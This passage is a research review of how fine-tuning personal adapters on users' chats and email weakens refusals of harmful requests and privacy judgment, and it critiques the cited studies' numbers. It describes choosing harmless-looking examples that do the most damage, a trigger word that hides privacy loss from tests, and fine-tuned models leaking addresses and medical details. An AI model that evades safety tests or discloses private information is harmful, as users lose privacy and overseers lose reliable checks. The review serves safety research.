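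Support conversations are only a partial guide to the effect of training on one person's data. Support staff give customers what they ask for, within the company's rules, so their replies show a model many examples of compliance. Email converted into instructions has the same bias, but raw chats between friends have less of it. The booking models also learned from thousands of exchanges on one subject, while most people's messages are more varied.

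The amount of training data differs less than it appears in the table. Counting repeats, Panza's adapters trained on roughly 800 to 4,100 examples over seven passes, while the character models probably trained on about 1,700. A small archive therefore doesn't guarantee light training. The booking study used 5,000 pairs, more than any of Panza's users had, but a heavy user of a chat app could easily have more.

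In terms of model size, the results apply well for now to adapters trained at home, which mostly use models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. It is uncertain whether larger models would keep more of their refusals. Zhao and colleagues tested none above 9 billion parameters, which they name as a limitation. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) offers some indirect evidence by measuring how far a trained persona spreads to subjects outside its training data. For a given pair of subjects, the relationship between how well a model learned the persona and how far the persona spread had about the same slope across model families and sizes. A larger model that learned a persona equally well should then spread it about equally far. But the study trained whole models rather than adapters, and it measured the spread of personas, not the loss of refusals.

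### Why the spread matters more than the mean

An average over 95 models is useful for judging whether a training method is dangerous in general, but each user of a personal adapter talks to only one model, which can be far from that average. In the character study, individual models ranged from refusing nearly every harmful request to refusing fewer than a quarter of them.

Suppose a company hosts 10,000 personal adapters, and the refusal rate was 98% before fine-tuning. Afterward it is 97% in 9,500 of them and 25% in the other 500. Most users need no fix, but 500 people have a model that answers three out of four harmful requests. The mean refusal rate is still 93.4%, so a company that looked only at the mean could mistake this for a slight loss across all the adapters and apply one fix to all of them.

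A spot check could easily miss those 500. If the company tests 20 adapters chosen at random, there is about a 36% chance ($0.95^{20}$) that none of them is weak. It would have to test 59 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one weak adapter. If all users shared a single model, one thorough test would cover everybody.

The adapters that weaken refusals most may also belong to the people for whom refusals matter most. In the character study, the models with the weakest refusals imitated the most aggressive speakers. If real adapters follow the same pattern, someone who writes threatening messages would get the assistant most willing to help write another. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) provides limited evidence of a similar pattern for vulnerable users, though it stored personal histories in the assistant's memory rather than its weights. Attacks tended to succeed more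 often for invented users with histories of emotional dependency than for those with routine histories.

Nobody yet knows how much refusal rates would vary among models trained on real people's data. They could vary far less than among models trained on the characters that RoleLLM selected for their distinctive ways of speaking. Email from nine people, as in Panza, would be enough for a first estimate if researchers trained each person's adapter several times to separate differences between people from differences between runs. They would need to report every adapter's refusal rate, because an average could hide one that had lost most of its refusals.

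## How the loss varies with data size, training settings, adapter rank and domain

Personal adapters may be trained on 60 messages or 10,000, in one pass at a low learning rate or ten passes at a high one. The evidence on which of these differences weakens refusals most is patchy because most studies change several settings at once. Every measurement of refusals below also comes from substitute data rather than from one person's archive.

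### Examples, updates and distance

The size of an archive doesn't determine how much training a model gets. If a run makes $E$ passes through $n$ examples in batches of $b$, it changes the weights about

$$T = \frac{nE}{b}$$

times. How far the weights end up from their original values is a separate matter again. It depends on the number of updates, the size of each one, and whether they keep pushing in the same direction. With AdamW, a very common optimizer, a typical update moves each trained weight by at most roughly the learning rate $\eta$. So $\eta T$ is a rough ceiling on how far any one weight can travel.

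Studies often vary data size, training settings, adapter rank and domain together. *Multitask Mayhem* (2024) reports training GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash for five epochs in batches of 16, but Llama-3.1-8B for one epoch in batches of 2, because computing power was limited. On the same dataset, Llama would train on each example once instead of five times but get 60% more updates. Llama's training also used a small adapter on a compressed copy of the model. If Llama's refusals weakened more or less than the other models', it would be impossible to tell which difference was responsible.

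### A user's archive, counted in updates

*Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (Tan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) trains a separate adapter for each user. In the benchmark it uses, the most active users' histories average 56 to 960 items, depending on the task. Training on a history of this size for three epochs at batch size 8 takes about 21 to 360 updates. The table compares these figures with three of the 2023 runs by Qi and colleagues, who trained all the weights of Llama-2-7b-Chat.

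| Training data | Examples | Epochs | Batch size | Updates | Harmfulness rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short user history | 56 | 3 | 8 | 21 | Not measured |
| Long user history | 960 | 3 | 8 | 360 | Not measured |
| Alpaca | About 50,000 | 1 | 128 | About 390 | 0.3% to 16.1% |
| Obedient new identity | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0% to 68.2% |
| Openly harmful examples | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0.3% to 50.0% |

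The long history has about a fiftieth as many examples as Alpaca but gets nearly as many updates. The number of updates is the more relevant measure, so having only a thousand messages is not reassuring.

In the identity test, each epoch was a single update, yet Llama-2's harmfulness rate was already 54.2% after three epochs and 72.1% after five. At that run's learning rate of 0.00005, ten updates could move each weight by about 0.0005, compared with about 0.008 for the Alpaca epoch. The identity run therefore did four times the damage while able to move each weight only about a sixteenth as far, which means that the direction of the updates mattered far more than their size.

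Those ten examples were written to produce obedience, but they show that 21 updates are more than enough to remove most refusals if the updates train the model to comply, so a small archive isn't safe just because it is small. Qi, Panda and colleagues tested a protective training objective of their own that has no restraining effect at the very start. They raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates, in case full-sized steps broke the model's refusals before the protection took effect. Ten updates would be about half the run for the short history.

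The example's batch size of 8 is a round figure. Tan and colleagues used batches of 3 to 16 and two or three epochs, which works out to about 30 to 960 updates. But their learning rate was 0.00001, a twentieth of the rate Vishnubhotla and colleagues used for their adapters, so comparing update counts alone would make the two studies look more alike than they are.

### Learning rate and batch size

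Qi and colleagues followed the official settings for Llama-2 for their main results, a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 128. They then tried a rate of 0.00005 with batches of 16, 32 and 64 on Alpaca. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage, which they attribute to larger and less stable updates.

A simpler explanation may be that smaller batches mean more updates. One epoch of Alpaca takes about 780 updates in batches of 64 and about 3,100 in batches of 16. A test that fixes the number of epochs can't separate the effects of noisier updates from the effects of more updates.

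In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan and colleagues tested the same settings on harmless examples they had selected for doing the most damage. Harmfulness rose as the learning rate went above 0.00005, then leveled off. With 100 selected examples, the damage was greatest at batch sizes between 10 and 20. But when they mixed selected examples into 2,000 ordinary ones, smaller batches did substantially more harm. They warn that this may put people with limited computing resources at greater risk.

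Most people who train at home use small batches, since a large batch needs a lot of memory. The Panza email assistant used batches of eight, smaller than any that Qi and colleagues tried in 2023. Home users also save memory by compressing the model, which may also make it more vulnerable. Fraser and colleagues cite experiments by Kumar and colleagues (2024) in which storing weights in 2 bits made models more vulnerable than storing them in 4 or 8.

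Learning rates can also distort comparisons between models. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that fine-tuning on two ordinary datasets weakened Llama-2's refusals but barely affected Gemma-1.1's, though they trained Gemma at a quarter of Llama-2's learning rate. Gemma's refusals may be more robust, or the lower learning rate may have preserved them.

A high learning rate can sometimes reduce the harm. Guan and colleagues also trained a model on 100 of their selected examples and then on 2,000 random ones, either from Dolly or from a set of clinical questions. Most of the harm from the first stage survived the second, but a higher learning rate in the second stage removed more of it, especially with the clinical data. This would make sense if a higher learning rate amplifies whatever the model is learning from the current data, and the ordinary data were moving it away from harmful behavior.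 If someone retrains an adapter every month on new messages, damage from one bad month could persist through several normal ones.

### More passes through the data

Studies disagree on whether training for more epochs makes a model more harmful. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on Alpaca, more epochs did not necessarily raise its harmfulness rate further. Fraser and colleagues report a small decrease in harmfulness from one epoch to five, and contrast this with Lyu and colleagues (2024), who found that harmfulness generally rose with the number of epochs.

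Qi and colleagues suggest that a model overfitted to Alpaca also gets worse at writing harmful answers. A poor answer would lower the rate just as a refusal would, so the decrease may not mean that refusals came back.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues can't explain why safety recovered after the second epoch in their experiments. The learning rate fell steadily towards zero during training, which makes the later epochs hard to interpret. Over five epochs, the average rate in the last is about a ninth of that in the first. The falling rate could explain why the damage stopped growing, but not why it shrank.

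A personal adapter may not recover its refusals even after many epochs. In that study, with the usual batch size of 16, the first two epochs amounted to about 275 updates on the smallest dataset and about 1,600 on the largest. Panza's Llama-3 adapters got roughly 100 to 520 updates over seven epochs. If the recovery depends on the number of updates rather than epochs, many personal adapters would finish training while their refusals were still getting weaker.

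### Number of examples

Guan and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison of data sizes. They trained Llama-2 on either 100 random examples or a whole dataset, and repeated each experiment three times. The table gives the average harm score, on a scale from 1 to 5, for the HEx-PHI requests.

| | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 100 random examples | 1.13 | 1.21 |
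| The whole dataset | 1.38 | 1.61 |
| 100 selected examples | 3.47 | 3.71 |

With random examples, more data did more damage. The effect is small, and for Alpaca it is not much bigger than the variation between repeated runs (the standard deviations are 0.14 before training and 0.16 after). Training on the whole datasets presumably also involved many more updates, so this doesn't show that the number of different examples matters in itself. Showing that would require training on 100 messages many times over and on 10,000 messages once, with the same number of updates, which none of these studies did.

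He and colleagues showed that training on 100 random examples can sometimes make a model less safe. The number of examples alone is a poor guide to the effect, which also depends on the training method and on how much refusal training the model had beforehand. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, full training on 100 Alpaca examples raised Llama-3.1's rate of unsafe answers to 75.4%. Two other copies of the model had first received extra refusal training, one on 256 safety examples and the other on 10,000. Neither gave unsafe answers before the Alpaca training, but afterwards their rates were 85.7% and 59.6% respectively. When the original model was trained with a LoRA adapter instead, it ended slightly safer than it began.

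This makes a common claim in the field misleading. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* says in its introduction that fine-tuning on merely 100 benign samples can severely degrade safety, and cites four studies. In two of them, by He and colleagues and by Guan and colleagues, the severe results came from 100 examples selected to cause damage. In a third, the 2023 study by Qi and colleagues, the test with 100 examples used openly harmful ones. The claim is true of some models under some settings, as the 75.4% shows, but it doesn't fairly describe what a random hundred emails would do.

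Which examples are used can matter more than how many. *DataShield* (2026) ranks Alpaca and Dolly examples by how far they shift a model's internal states towards compliance. Fine-tuning on the top 1,000 produced higher attack success rates in Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 than any other selection of 1,000 it compared. With the examples Guan and colleagues selected, harm peaked at around 50 to 100 examples and declined as they added more, probably because the added examples were less extreme and diluted the rest.

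They also found that when just 20 of 2,000 training examples (1%) were selected ones, the model became significantly more harmful than after training on 2,000 random examples. If those were the 20 highest-ranked examples in Dolly, a random sample of 2,000 would contain about three of them. So an archive of 2,000 messages can be risky even if most of them are ordinary, as long as it has more strange messages than a random sample would.

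### Rank and adapted layers

A low rank sounds like a limit on damage. In principle it isn't much of one. Suppose $\hat r$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, that Arditi and colleagues removed from models' internal states to stop them refusing. To prevent a weight matrix $W$ from writing anything along that direction, replace it with

$$W' = W - \hat r\,\hat r^\top W$$

The change is the column $-\hat r$ multiplied by the row $\hat r^\top W$, so a rank-1 adapter can represent it. A rank-8 adapter can represent this change plus seven others of rank 1.

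The choice of layers to adapt may limit damage more. Removing the direction this way requires changing every matrix that writes to the model's running internal state. An adapter attached only to the query and value matrices, which help decide what information moves between words, can't make those changes directly, but it could still disrupt refusals by changing what reaches the other matrices.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained adapters with ranks of 16 and 64, either on the query and value matrices or on all the linear layers, for each of four models and five datasets. In Llama-3.1-8B, these adapters range from about 7 million to about 168 million trainable parameters. Many tools multiply $BA$ by $\alpha/r$, where $\alpha$ is a constant that the user sets, so changing the rank alone also changes the size of the adapter's effect. The researchers avoided this confound by setting $\alpha$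 equal to the rank, which keeps the multiplier at 1.

They report only the average and spread across the four configurations, not the separate effects of rank and layers, so their results don't show whether rank 64 is riskier than rank 16. Li and colleagues also compared ranks in *SaLoRA*, but they measured changes in internal features, not refusals.

Rank had a clear effect in text-to-image models, which draw pictures from written descriptions. These models don't refuse requests. Instead, developers alter them to stop producing content such as nudity or gore. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of this protection survives harmless fine-tuning. It tested four safety methods on three versions of Stable Diffusion, using adapters of ranks 4, 8 and 16 trained on about 5,000 ordinary captioned photographs. In all 12 combinations of method and model, the robustness score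 fell each time the rank went up. For one method, UCE, it fell from 0.923 to 0.819 to 0.671.

The score makes the effect look larger than it is. Alam and colleagues define it as

$$R = \frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the rise in harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100. By this formula, going from rank 4 to rank 16 added no more than about 2.3 points of harmfulness in any combination. The published scores don't all fit the formula, though. One method that allowed almost no harmful images to begin with has a score of 1.000 after adapter training, which would require harmfulness to fall by more than seven points. The direction of the effect is therefore easier to trust than its size.

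Alam and colleagues also compared adapters with full training. Of the 11 safety methods they tested, six scored better with adapters, four scored worse and one was unchanged. But they trained the adapters for one to three epochs and the full models for 10 to 20, so the adapters' modest advantage may come from shorter training.

In some methods for personal adapters, a high rank doesn't require many parameters per user. *Aplaud* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) first trains one adapter on everyone's survey answers, then keeps its main directions fixed and gives each user a small table of numbers that reweights and mixes them. At rank 64, this table has 4,096 numbers per weight matrix, compared with 524,288 for a separate adapter of the same rank. A further small correction adds 8,192 numbers. Fixed directions should limit how one person's data can change the model, but that would protect refusals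 only if the shared directions had little to do with refusing.

### Domain and length of reply

Researchers who compare domains usually change the amount of data as well. In the 2023 experiments, Llama-2's harmfulness rate was lowest after fine-tuning on Dolly, higher after Alpaca and highest after LLaVA-Instruct. This order could reflect the length of training rather than the content of the datasets, because at batch size 128 the runs took about 115, 390 and 625 updates (if each image in LLaVA-Instruct counts as one example).

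Alam and colleagues, again working with image models, kept each dataset at roughly 5,000 examples. Average robustness was lower for nine of the 11 safety methods when captions were in Arabic, Spanish, French or Hindi instead of English. It was higher for seven of the methods when the images were artistic or medical. If the language result carried over to chat models, which is a big assumption, people who don't write in English would be at greater risk.

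The length of the replies may matter more than their subject. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used datasets ranging from multiple-choice science, where the answer is always one token, to Alpaca, where it averages 676 tokens. They recommend also measuring how improbable each answer is under another language model to catch the one-letter answers that the short formats caused, since incoherent answers tend to be improbable.

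Training on short answers can also make a model actually comply with harmful requests. Guan and colleagues trained Llama-2 on random examples grouped by answer length. When the answers had fewer than four tokens, harmfulness was exceptionally high and refusals fell sharply, probably because all of the training on such short answers falls on the opening tokens. They tested this on only one category of HEx-PHI requests, and the harm was limited because the model's answers also became very short. Asked to recommend an addictive medicine, one model trained on single-token answers replied with just the name of an illegal drug.

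This is a worry for personal chats, which are full of replies like "ok" and "on my way". Emails are longer and should be safer in this respect. WeClone merges quick messages into longer ones, which might protect refusals a little. Tan and colleagues train per-user adapters on seven tasks, and in four of them, such as predicting how many stars a user would give a product, the target is very short, averaging no more than two tokens.

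### Whether there is a scaling law

A scaling law would let a developer calculate the expected loss of refusals from the size of an archive, the adapter rank and the number of updates. Researchers have fitted such laws to forgetting, but not to refusals.

The closest result is in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024), which used LoRA. It measured forgetting by how far the model's predictions moved from those it made before fine-tuning, and found that forgetting follows a shifted power law in the number of trained parameters and the number of updates. Forgetting also increased linearly as the model fit its new data better. Safety suffered as well, but the law covers only the change in predictions. An adapter that changed how the model greets users would therefore count as causing forgetting, even if the model still refused to write malware.

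*AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) fits another power law, which describes how the number of fine-tuning tokens and the model's size affect its loss on the kind of text it was pretrained on. The law needs separate constants for each of 12 domains, so even for ordinary forgetting, a law fitted to one kind of text doesn't transfer directly to another.

Springer and colleagues derive a law for safety in which damage grows as the fourth power of training time, but it is theoretical and applies only early in training. If the first updates already hit the sensitive directions, the damage grows as the square instead. Their experiments compared datasets and didn't trace the damage over time, so they didn't test either exponent. The exponents also don't predict the harmfulness rate measured in the identity test. Going from three updates to five should multiply the damage by 7.7 under the fourth power and by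 2.8 under the square, but the rate rose by a factor of 1.3. This isn't a fair test of the theory, which concerns the probabilities of good replies and not a rate that can't exceed 100%.

A simple power law would also have the wrong shape, because it can only rise or only fall. As the number of epochs, the number of selected examples and the batch size increased, the measured damage rose over some ranges and fell over others. A power law seems more likely to fit the effect of the learning rate, since Alam and colleagues found that protection in image models declined smoothly as they raised the rate a hundredfold.

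The content of the training data is a bigger obstacle to predicting how many refusals a model will lose. The character models that Zhao and colleagues trained had similar amounts of data and the same training method, yet some kept nearly all their refusals and others lost most of them. A formula based only on data size, adapter rank and number of updates would have predicted about the same loss of refusals for all of them.

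## Privacy refusals after training on personal conversations

Suppose an assistant can read its user's mailbox, which includes an email from a clinic about her operation. A colleague writes to ask why she is away this week. The assistant should reply that she will be back on Monday and not mention the operation. This is a privacy refusal. It differs from refusing to write malware because the colleague's question is innocent, and the assistant could properly tell the user's doctor about the operation.

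In a good privacy refusal, the assistant often does the task but omits one detail. A search for apologies would miss such a refusal, and so would a judge model that checks for harmful content.

### Two ways to reveal the operation

The assistant could read the clinic's email and wrongly decide to tell the colleague about it, which is a misjudged disclosure. A model trained on the user's mail could instead reproduce the detail from its weights, which is memorization leakage. Deleting the clinic's email from the mailbox would prevent only the first kind of leak.

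Training a personal adapter might weaken the model's judgment about information in its prompt, and it might also store new information in the weights. These problems need different remedies. Stripping phone numbers from the training data, as WeClone does, keeps the model from memorizing them but doesn't teach it when to withhold a phone number that appears in its prompt.

Disclosures are judged by contextual privacy, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea that information should flow only as the norms of its setting allow. *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes each flow by five elements: the type of information, the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient, and the means or conditions of sending it. Changing any of them can change whether the flow is acceptable.

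### How researchers test contextual privacy

Shao and colleagues collected 493 information flows that break a privacy norm, drawing on American privacy laws, research on vulnerable groups and suggestions from crowd workers. They expanded each into a short story and then into a record of an assistant at work. In one record, John wants help with an email to his manager, and the assistant finds a lunch with a recruiter in his calendar.

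PrivacyLens scores a model on two tasks. In the first, the model answers whether sharing the information would be acceptable, and the correct answer is always no. In the second, it writes the actual message, and a classifier checks whether a reader could infer the sensitive detail from it. The two scores can differ widely. GPT-4 answered correctly in 97.6% of the cases but leaked the information in 26.4% of its messages. Llama-3-8B answered correctly in only 31.4% but leaked in 21.3% of its messages, the lowest rate of the nine models. It still had the lowest rate when Shao and colleagues counted only messages that did what the user wanted.

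In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested what a model does with a long list of facts about its user. They invented 10 people with an average of 147 facts each, put all of a person's facts in the prompt, and asked the model to write messages to recipients such as a landlord or a financial adviser. GPT-5 labeled which facts each message needed and which it should leave out, from the viewpoint of three personas with different attitudes to privacy. The researchers kept only the labels on which all three personas agreed.

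The violation rate is the share of facts that the model reveals at least once where it shouldn't, and completeness is the share of necessary facts that it includes. Neither number means much alone, because a model that reveals nothing has a violation rate of 0% but also a completeness of 0%. GPT-4o had a violation rate of 14.8% and a completeness of 44.0%, while Qwen-3 32B had 69.1% and 57.6%.

The violation rate also grows with use. If a model reveals a certain fact with probability $p$ each time it writes a message, the chance that it does so at least once in $n$ attempts is

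$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of producing a violation, the chance of at least one violation in five attempts is 23%. Over 40 tasks, GPT-5's violation rate was 9.6% with one attempt at each task and 25.1% with five.

### Assistants that don't ask first

In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) tested whether apparently harmless fine-tuning damages contextual privacy. They used GPT-4o-mini to write 3,000 requests to an office assistant, each with two replies that do the task equally well but differ in whether the assistant asks before using personal information from elsewhere. In one example, the user wants a reminder of their last appointment, and both replies give the doctor's name, the date and the time. The control reply then offers further help with the appointment. The other, which the researchers call helpful, mentions that the user had been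 discussing back pain and offers articles about it.

They trained one copy of each of six models on the helpful replies and another on the control replies. They trained the five OpenAI models for one pass through the data on OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and trained a LoRA adapter for Llama-3-8B over 10 passes. The table gives the percentage of PrivacyLens cases that each model got right.

| Model | Before training | Helpful replies | Control replies |
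|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.1 | 5.6 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.5 | 50.5 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.3 | 11.9 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.2 | 1.6 | 82.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.5 | 39.6 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 72.4 | 24.6 | 62.0 |

Goel and colleagues report a mean relative drop in score of 70.2% after training on the helpful replies, against less than 1.5% for the controls. A relative drop is the fall as a share of the starting score, so GPT-4.1's fall from 91.1 to 5.6 is a drop of 94%. The control figure doesn't match the published scores. In those scores, three of the six control models lost between 14% and 17%, and the average loss was about 7.5%. Teaching a model to ask first therefore didn't fully preserve its judgment. The central finding still stands, because in every model the helpful replies left the score at least 26 points below the control replies.

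It is less clear that the training data were harmless. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to write a reply that "crosses boundaries" and to note which privacy norm it violated. The reply in the appointment example only gives information back to the person it concerns, which is hardly a breach. Still, all 3,000 examples were designed to push the model in one direction. In that respect they are more like the ten obedience conversations from the 2023 study by Qi and colleagues than like the messages in an inbox.

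The score is also hard to interpret. In the published prompt, the models had to choose (A) if including the information would be acceptable and (B) if it would not. This tests judgment, which the figures for GPT-4 and Llama-3-8B show to be a poor predictor of what a model writes. The right answer is always no, so random guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o-mini scored 1.6%, so it answered yes almost every time. It may have lost the ability to recognize privacy violations, or it may have learned to approve whatever the user seems to want. Cases where sharing is right would help distinguish these explanations, but PrivacyLens doesn't include any.

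CIMemories gives better evidence about behavior because the models actually wrote messages. The average drop on 100 of its scenarios was 15%, far smaller than on PrivacyLens. In one scenario, GPT-4.1 had to write to a team lead requesting a different project for a woman whose professional license had been suspended. The original model referred vaguely to changes in her work schedule. The fine-tuned model mentioned "the licensing situation", which she might well have wanted to keep from her team lead.

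In 74% of its leaks, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 shared stored identifiers that the task didn't require, usually home addresses. In the rest, it gave too much medical or legal detail to a recipient who had some reason to hear from the user. Goel and colleagues counted leaks but didn't measure whether the messages included all the necessary facts, so the fine-tuned models may have shared more of everything, including those facts.

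### Sympathetic conversations and customer support

Goel and colleagues next fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini on data that nobody had designed to affect privacy, using 3,000 examples from each of several collections. EmpatheticDialogues contains conversations about emotional situations, and the model learns to reply as the sympathetic listener. TweetSumm contains real exchanges between customers and support staff. The table shows the relative drop on PrivacyLens.

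| Training data | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic conversations | 20.4% | 24.3% |
| The same, with demographic details | 22.1% | 33.3% |
| The same, with demographic and financial details | 24.2% | 28.5% |
| Customer support | 18.9% | 17.1% |
| Program code with added logging | 18.8% | 20.2% |

Training on school mathematics caused a drop of only 1.7%, so fine-tuning by itself doesn't explain these losses. For GPT-4o-mini, training on the cautious control replies caused a drop of only 2%, so the drops of 17% to 24% from ordinary conversations look like a real effect of their content. The evidence is weaker for GPT-4.1-mini, which dropped 14% with the control replies, so the conversations did only slightly more damage than data written to respect privacy.

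The second and third rows are the most relevant to personal data. Goel and colleagues placed an invented profile before each conversation, such as one for a 67-year-old nurse in Milwaukee with a paid-off mortgage. The drop grew in both models, even though the replies never used the profile. More information didn't always make the drop larger, since adding financial details to the demographic ones made it smaller in GPT-4o-mini.

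The code is the strangest case because it involves no people. The researchers had a model add statements that print a program's internal variables, and they suggest that models trained on the resulting code learned to treat any available information as fit to reveal. That is possible, but they didn't test it. Sympathy, parcel complaints and logging statements each caused a loss of about a fifth, so the losses could also share a cause unrelated to personal information, such as a greater readiness to answer yes.

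### What changes inside the model

Goel and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B before and after training on the helpful replies to find where the loss arises. They decoded the model's internal state at each layer on 50 PrivacyLens scenarios to see whether it favored sharing or withholding the information. The original model's states favored neither answer through the early layers and favored withholding near the end. After fine-tuning, they favored neither answer through most layers and favored sharing in the last ones.

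They also calculated a privacy direction at each layer $\ell$, as the difference between the average internal state $h^\ell$ for safe responses and for leaky ones:

$$v^\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{safe}}\left[h^\ell\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{leaky}}\left[h^\ell\right]$$

If fine-tuning does not change the direction, the cosine similarity between the old and new versions is 1. For commonsense questions, the similarity stayed close to 1 across all layers. For privacy, it fell sharply from about layer 25 of 32 and reached −0.75 in the final layer, meaning that the direction had roughly reversed. Goel and colleagues conclude that privacy representations are unusually fragile.

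The reversal in the final layer is only weak evidence for this, because any model that has switched from no to yes on privacy questions should show that reversal, whatever caused the switch. The divergence in the layers just before the final one is more informative.

A single direction may also miss much of what a model represents about privacy. Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, found separate directions for the type of information, the recipient and the conditions of sharing. On scenarios from an earlier benchmark, the main direction did worse than chance at distinguishing appropriate flows of information from inappropriate ones (an AUROC of 0.43, where 0.5 is chance), while three directions together reached 0.77. They extracted their directions by a different method, so this doesn't refute the analysis of Llama-3-8B, but the other parts of that model's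 representation of privacy may have survived the training.

Their study also found that Llama-3.1-8B's internal states separated appropriate from inappropriate sharing almost perfectly, yet the model disclosed private information in 42.5% of 200 role-play scenarios. Fine-tuning might therefore weaken the link between recognizing that something is private and withholding it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* proposes a similar explanation for why models stop refusing harmful requests.

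### Filtering and mixing the training data

Goel and colleagues used the privacy direction to look for the training examples that do the most damage. They gave each example the score $\langle h^\ell, v^\ell\rangle$, which is low when the model's internal state for that example points away from the privacy-preserving side. One of the lowest scores went to a conversation in which someone felt claustrophobic on a crowded train and the listener sympathized. A technical exchange about icons on an Apple Watch scored much higher. The researchers suggest that the risk comes more from first-person accounts of feelings and experiences that the assistant affirms than from names or numbers. However, an angry complaint about misdelivered parcels scored almost as low as the train conversation, so the pattern isn't consistent.

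Removing the lowest-scoring tenth of the empathetic conversations reduced the drop from 24.3% to 14.9% in GPT-4o-mini and from 20.4% to 11.1% in GPT-4.1-mini. The paper reports no run that removed a random tenth, but removing 300 random examples out of 3,000 seems unlikely to help this much. The scores presumably came from Llama-3-8B, since OpenAI doesn't expose the internal states of its models. If so, a user could filter data for one model using scores from another.

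Filtering would make a personal adapter worse, because it would probably remove the messages in which people tell friends and relatives how they feel. Those messages are the most important ones for an assistant that imitates someone's private writing.

Mixing in cautious examples reduced the loss of accuracy more gradually. GPT-4o-mini's relative drop in accuracy on PrivacyLens was 98.1% when all the training replies were helpful, 92.6% when 90% were, 82.0% at three-quarters and 65.0% at half. A 65.0% drop would leave the model getting about 29% of the cases right, compared with 84% before training.

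Training a model specifically to decide what to disclose can also improve contextual privacy. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that one such method reduced a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's violation rate on 48 CIMemories tasks from about 26% to below 5%.

### A loss that other safety tests miss

Goel and colleagues call the loss silent. After training on empathetic conversations or customer support, the models' scores on AgentHarm, a set of openly malicious tasks for AI agents, changed by at most 2%, and their commonsense scores held steady or improved. A developer who ran only these tests would not notice the loss. Goel and colleagues also tied the loss to a trigger word, so that a model passed even a privacy test unless the word was present.

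The stable AgentHarm scores seem to conflict with the studies in which harmless data weakened refusals of harmful requests. One likely reason is that the AgentHarm results come from models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, where Fraser and colleagues suspected added safeguards. Those safeguards may have preserved the models' general refusals. A provider that checks fine-tuned models against its usage policies might reject a model that helps with fraud but approve one that tells a colleague about an operation. An adapter trained at home has no such safeguards, and Goel and colleagues report no AgentHarm scores for Llama-3-8B, the only open model they trained.

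The tests also differ in how closely they resemble the training data. AgentHarm's tasks are plainly malicious, like the blunt AdvBench commands that Llama-2 mostly kept refusing after fine-tuning. PrivacyLens uses everyday tasks, such as sending an email or message, that are closer to ordinary conversations with an assistant. Training on such conversations should therefore change the model's behavior on PrivacyLens first.

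A forced choice between yes and no may exaggerate the contrast. If a model's probability of withholding information was only slightly above one half in many of the cases, a small shift toward disclosure would reverse all those answers. A shift of the same size might not change the results on malicious tasks, which take many steps to complete.

Privacy refusals don't always fail on their own. In the booking-support study, the same training made the open models lose general refusals and leak personal details. This fits the idea that OpenAI's safeguards account for part of the difference. The AgentHarm result therefore offers someone with a personal adapter little reassurance about harmful requests, and they would need to test privacy separately.

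### Personal details stored in the weights

Fine-tuning raises the probability of the target replies, including any names, addresses and phone numbers in them. In *Does fine-tuning GPT-3 with the OpenAI API leak personally-identifiable information?* (2023), Sun, Zemour and colleagues measured how much of this information a fine-tuned model reproduces. They trained a version of GPT-3 to write an email from a subject line, using 149 messages from Enron, the energy company whose internal mail became public after its collapse. The smallest archive in the Panza study is almost exactly the same size, although the Enron messages came from more than one person.

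The emails that the model then wrote contained over a quarter of the personal details in its training data. Subject lines from outside the training set produced nearly as many details as those from inside it, so a user writing about something new could have come across them by accident. The figure of over a quarter probably overstates how much private information the model learned from fine-tuning. In a related experiment, Sun and colleagues counted company names, dates and sums of money as personal details, and only 51 of the 257 items were names of people. They also didn't subtract what GPT-3 could have produced without fine-tuning, and it may already have been trained on the Enron emails, which had been public for years.

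*The Janus Interface* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2023) showed that fine-tuning can itself create a privacy risk by making personal information from a model's original training accessible again. After fine-tuning on just 10 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed nearly 70% of the email addresses tested. Those addresses came from its original training and did not have to be in the fine-tuning data.

In *Sleeping Secrets* (October 2026), Li, Chen and colleagues tested how far this depends on the model's earlier training. They used six models of up to about 4 billion parameters that had learned Enron names and addresses, then become worse at recalling them after training on other text. Small adapters raised the share of addresses recovered by 6 to 21 percentage points. The same adapters raised it from 42% to 63% in a model previously trained on the addresses, but had no effect on a matched model that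 hadn't been. The effect was much weaker when names and addresses were paired at random, probably because a work address can be partly predicted from a name.

If someone retrains a personal model on new messages every month, the model may stop mentioning something from last year's mail, but a later round of training could bring it back. This is an extrapolation, since the experiment used lists of addresses, not private messages.

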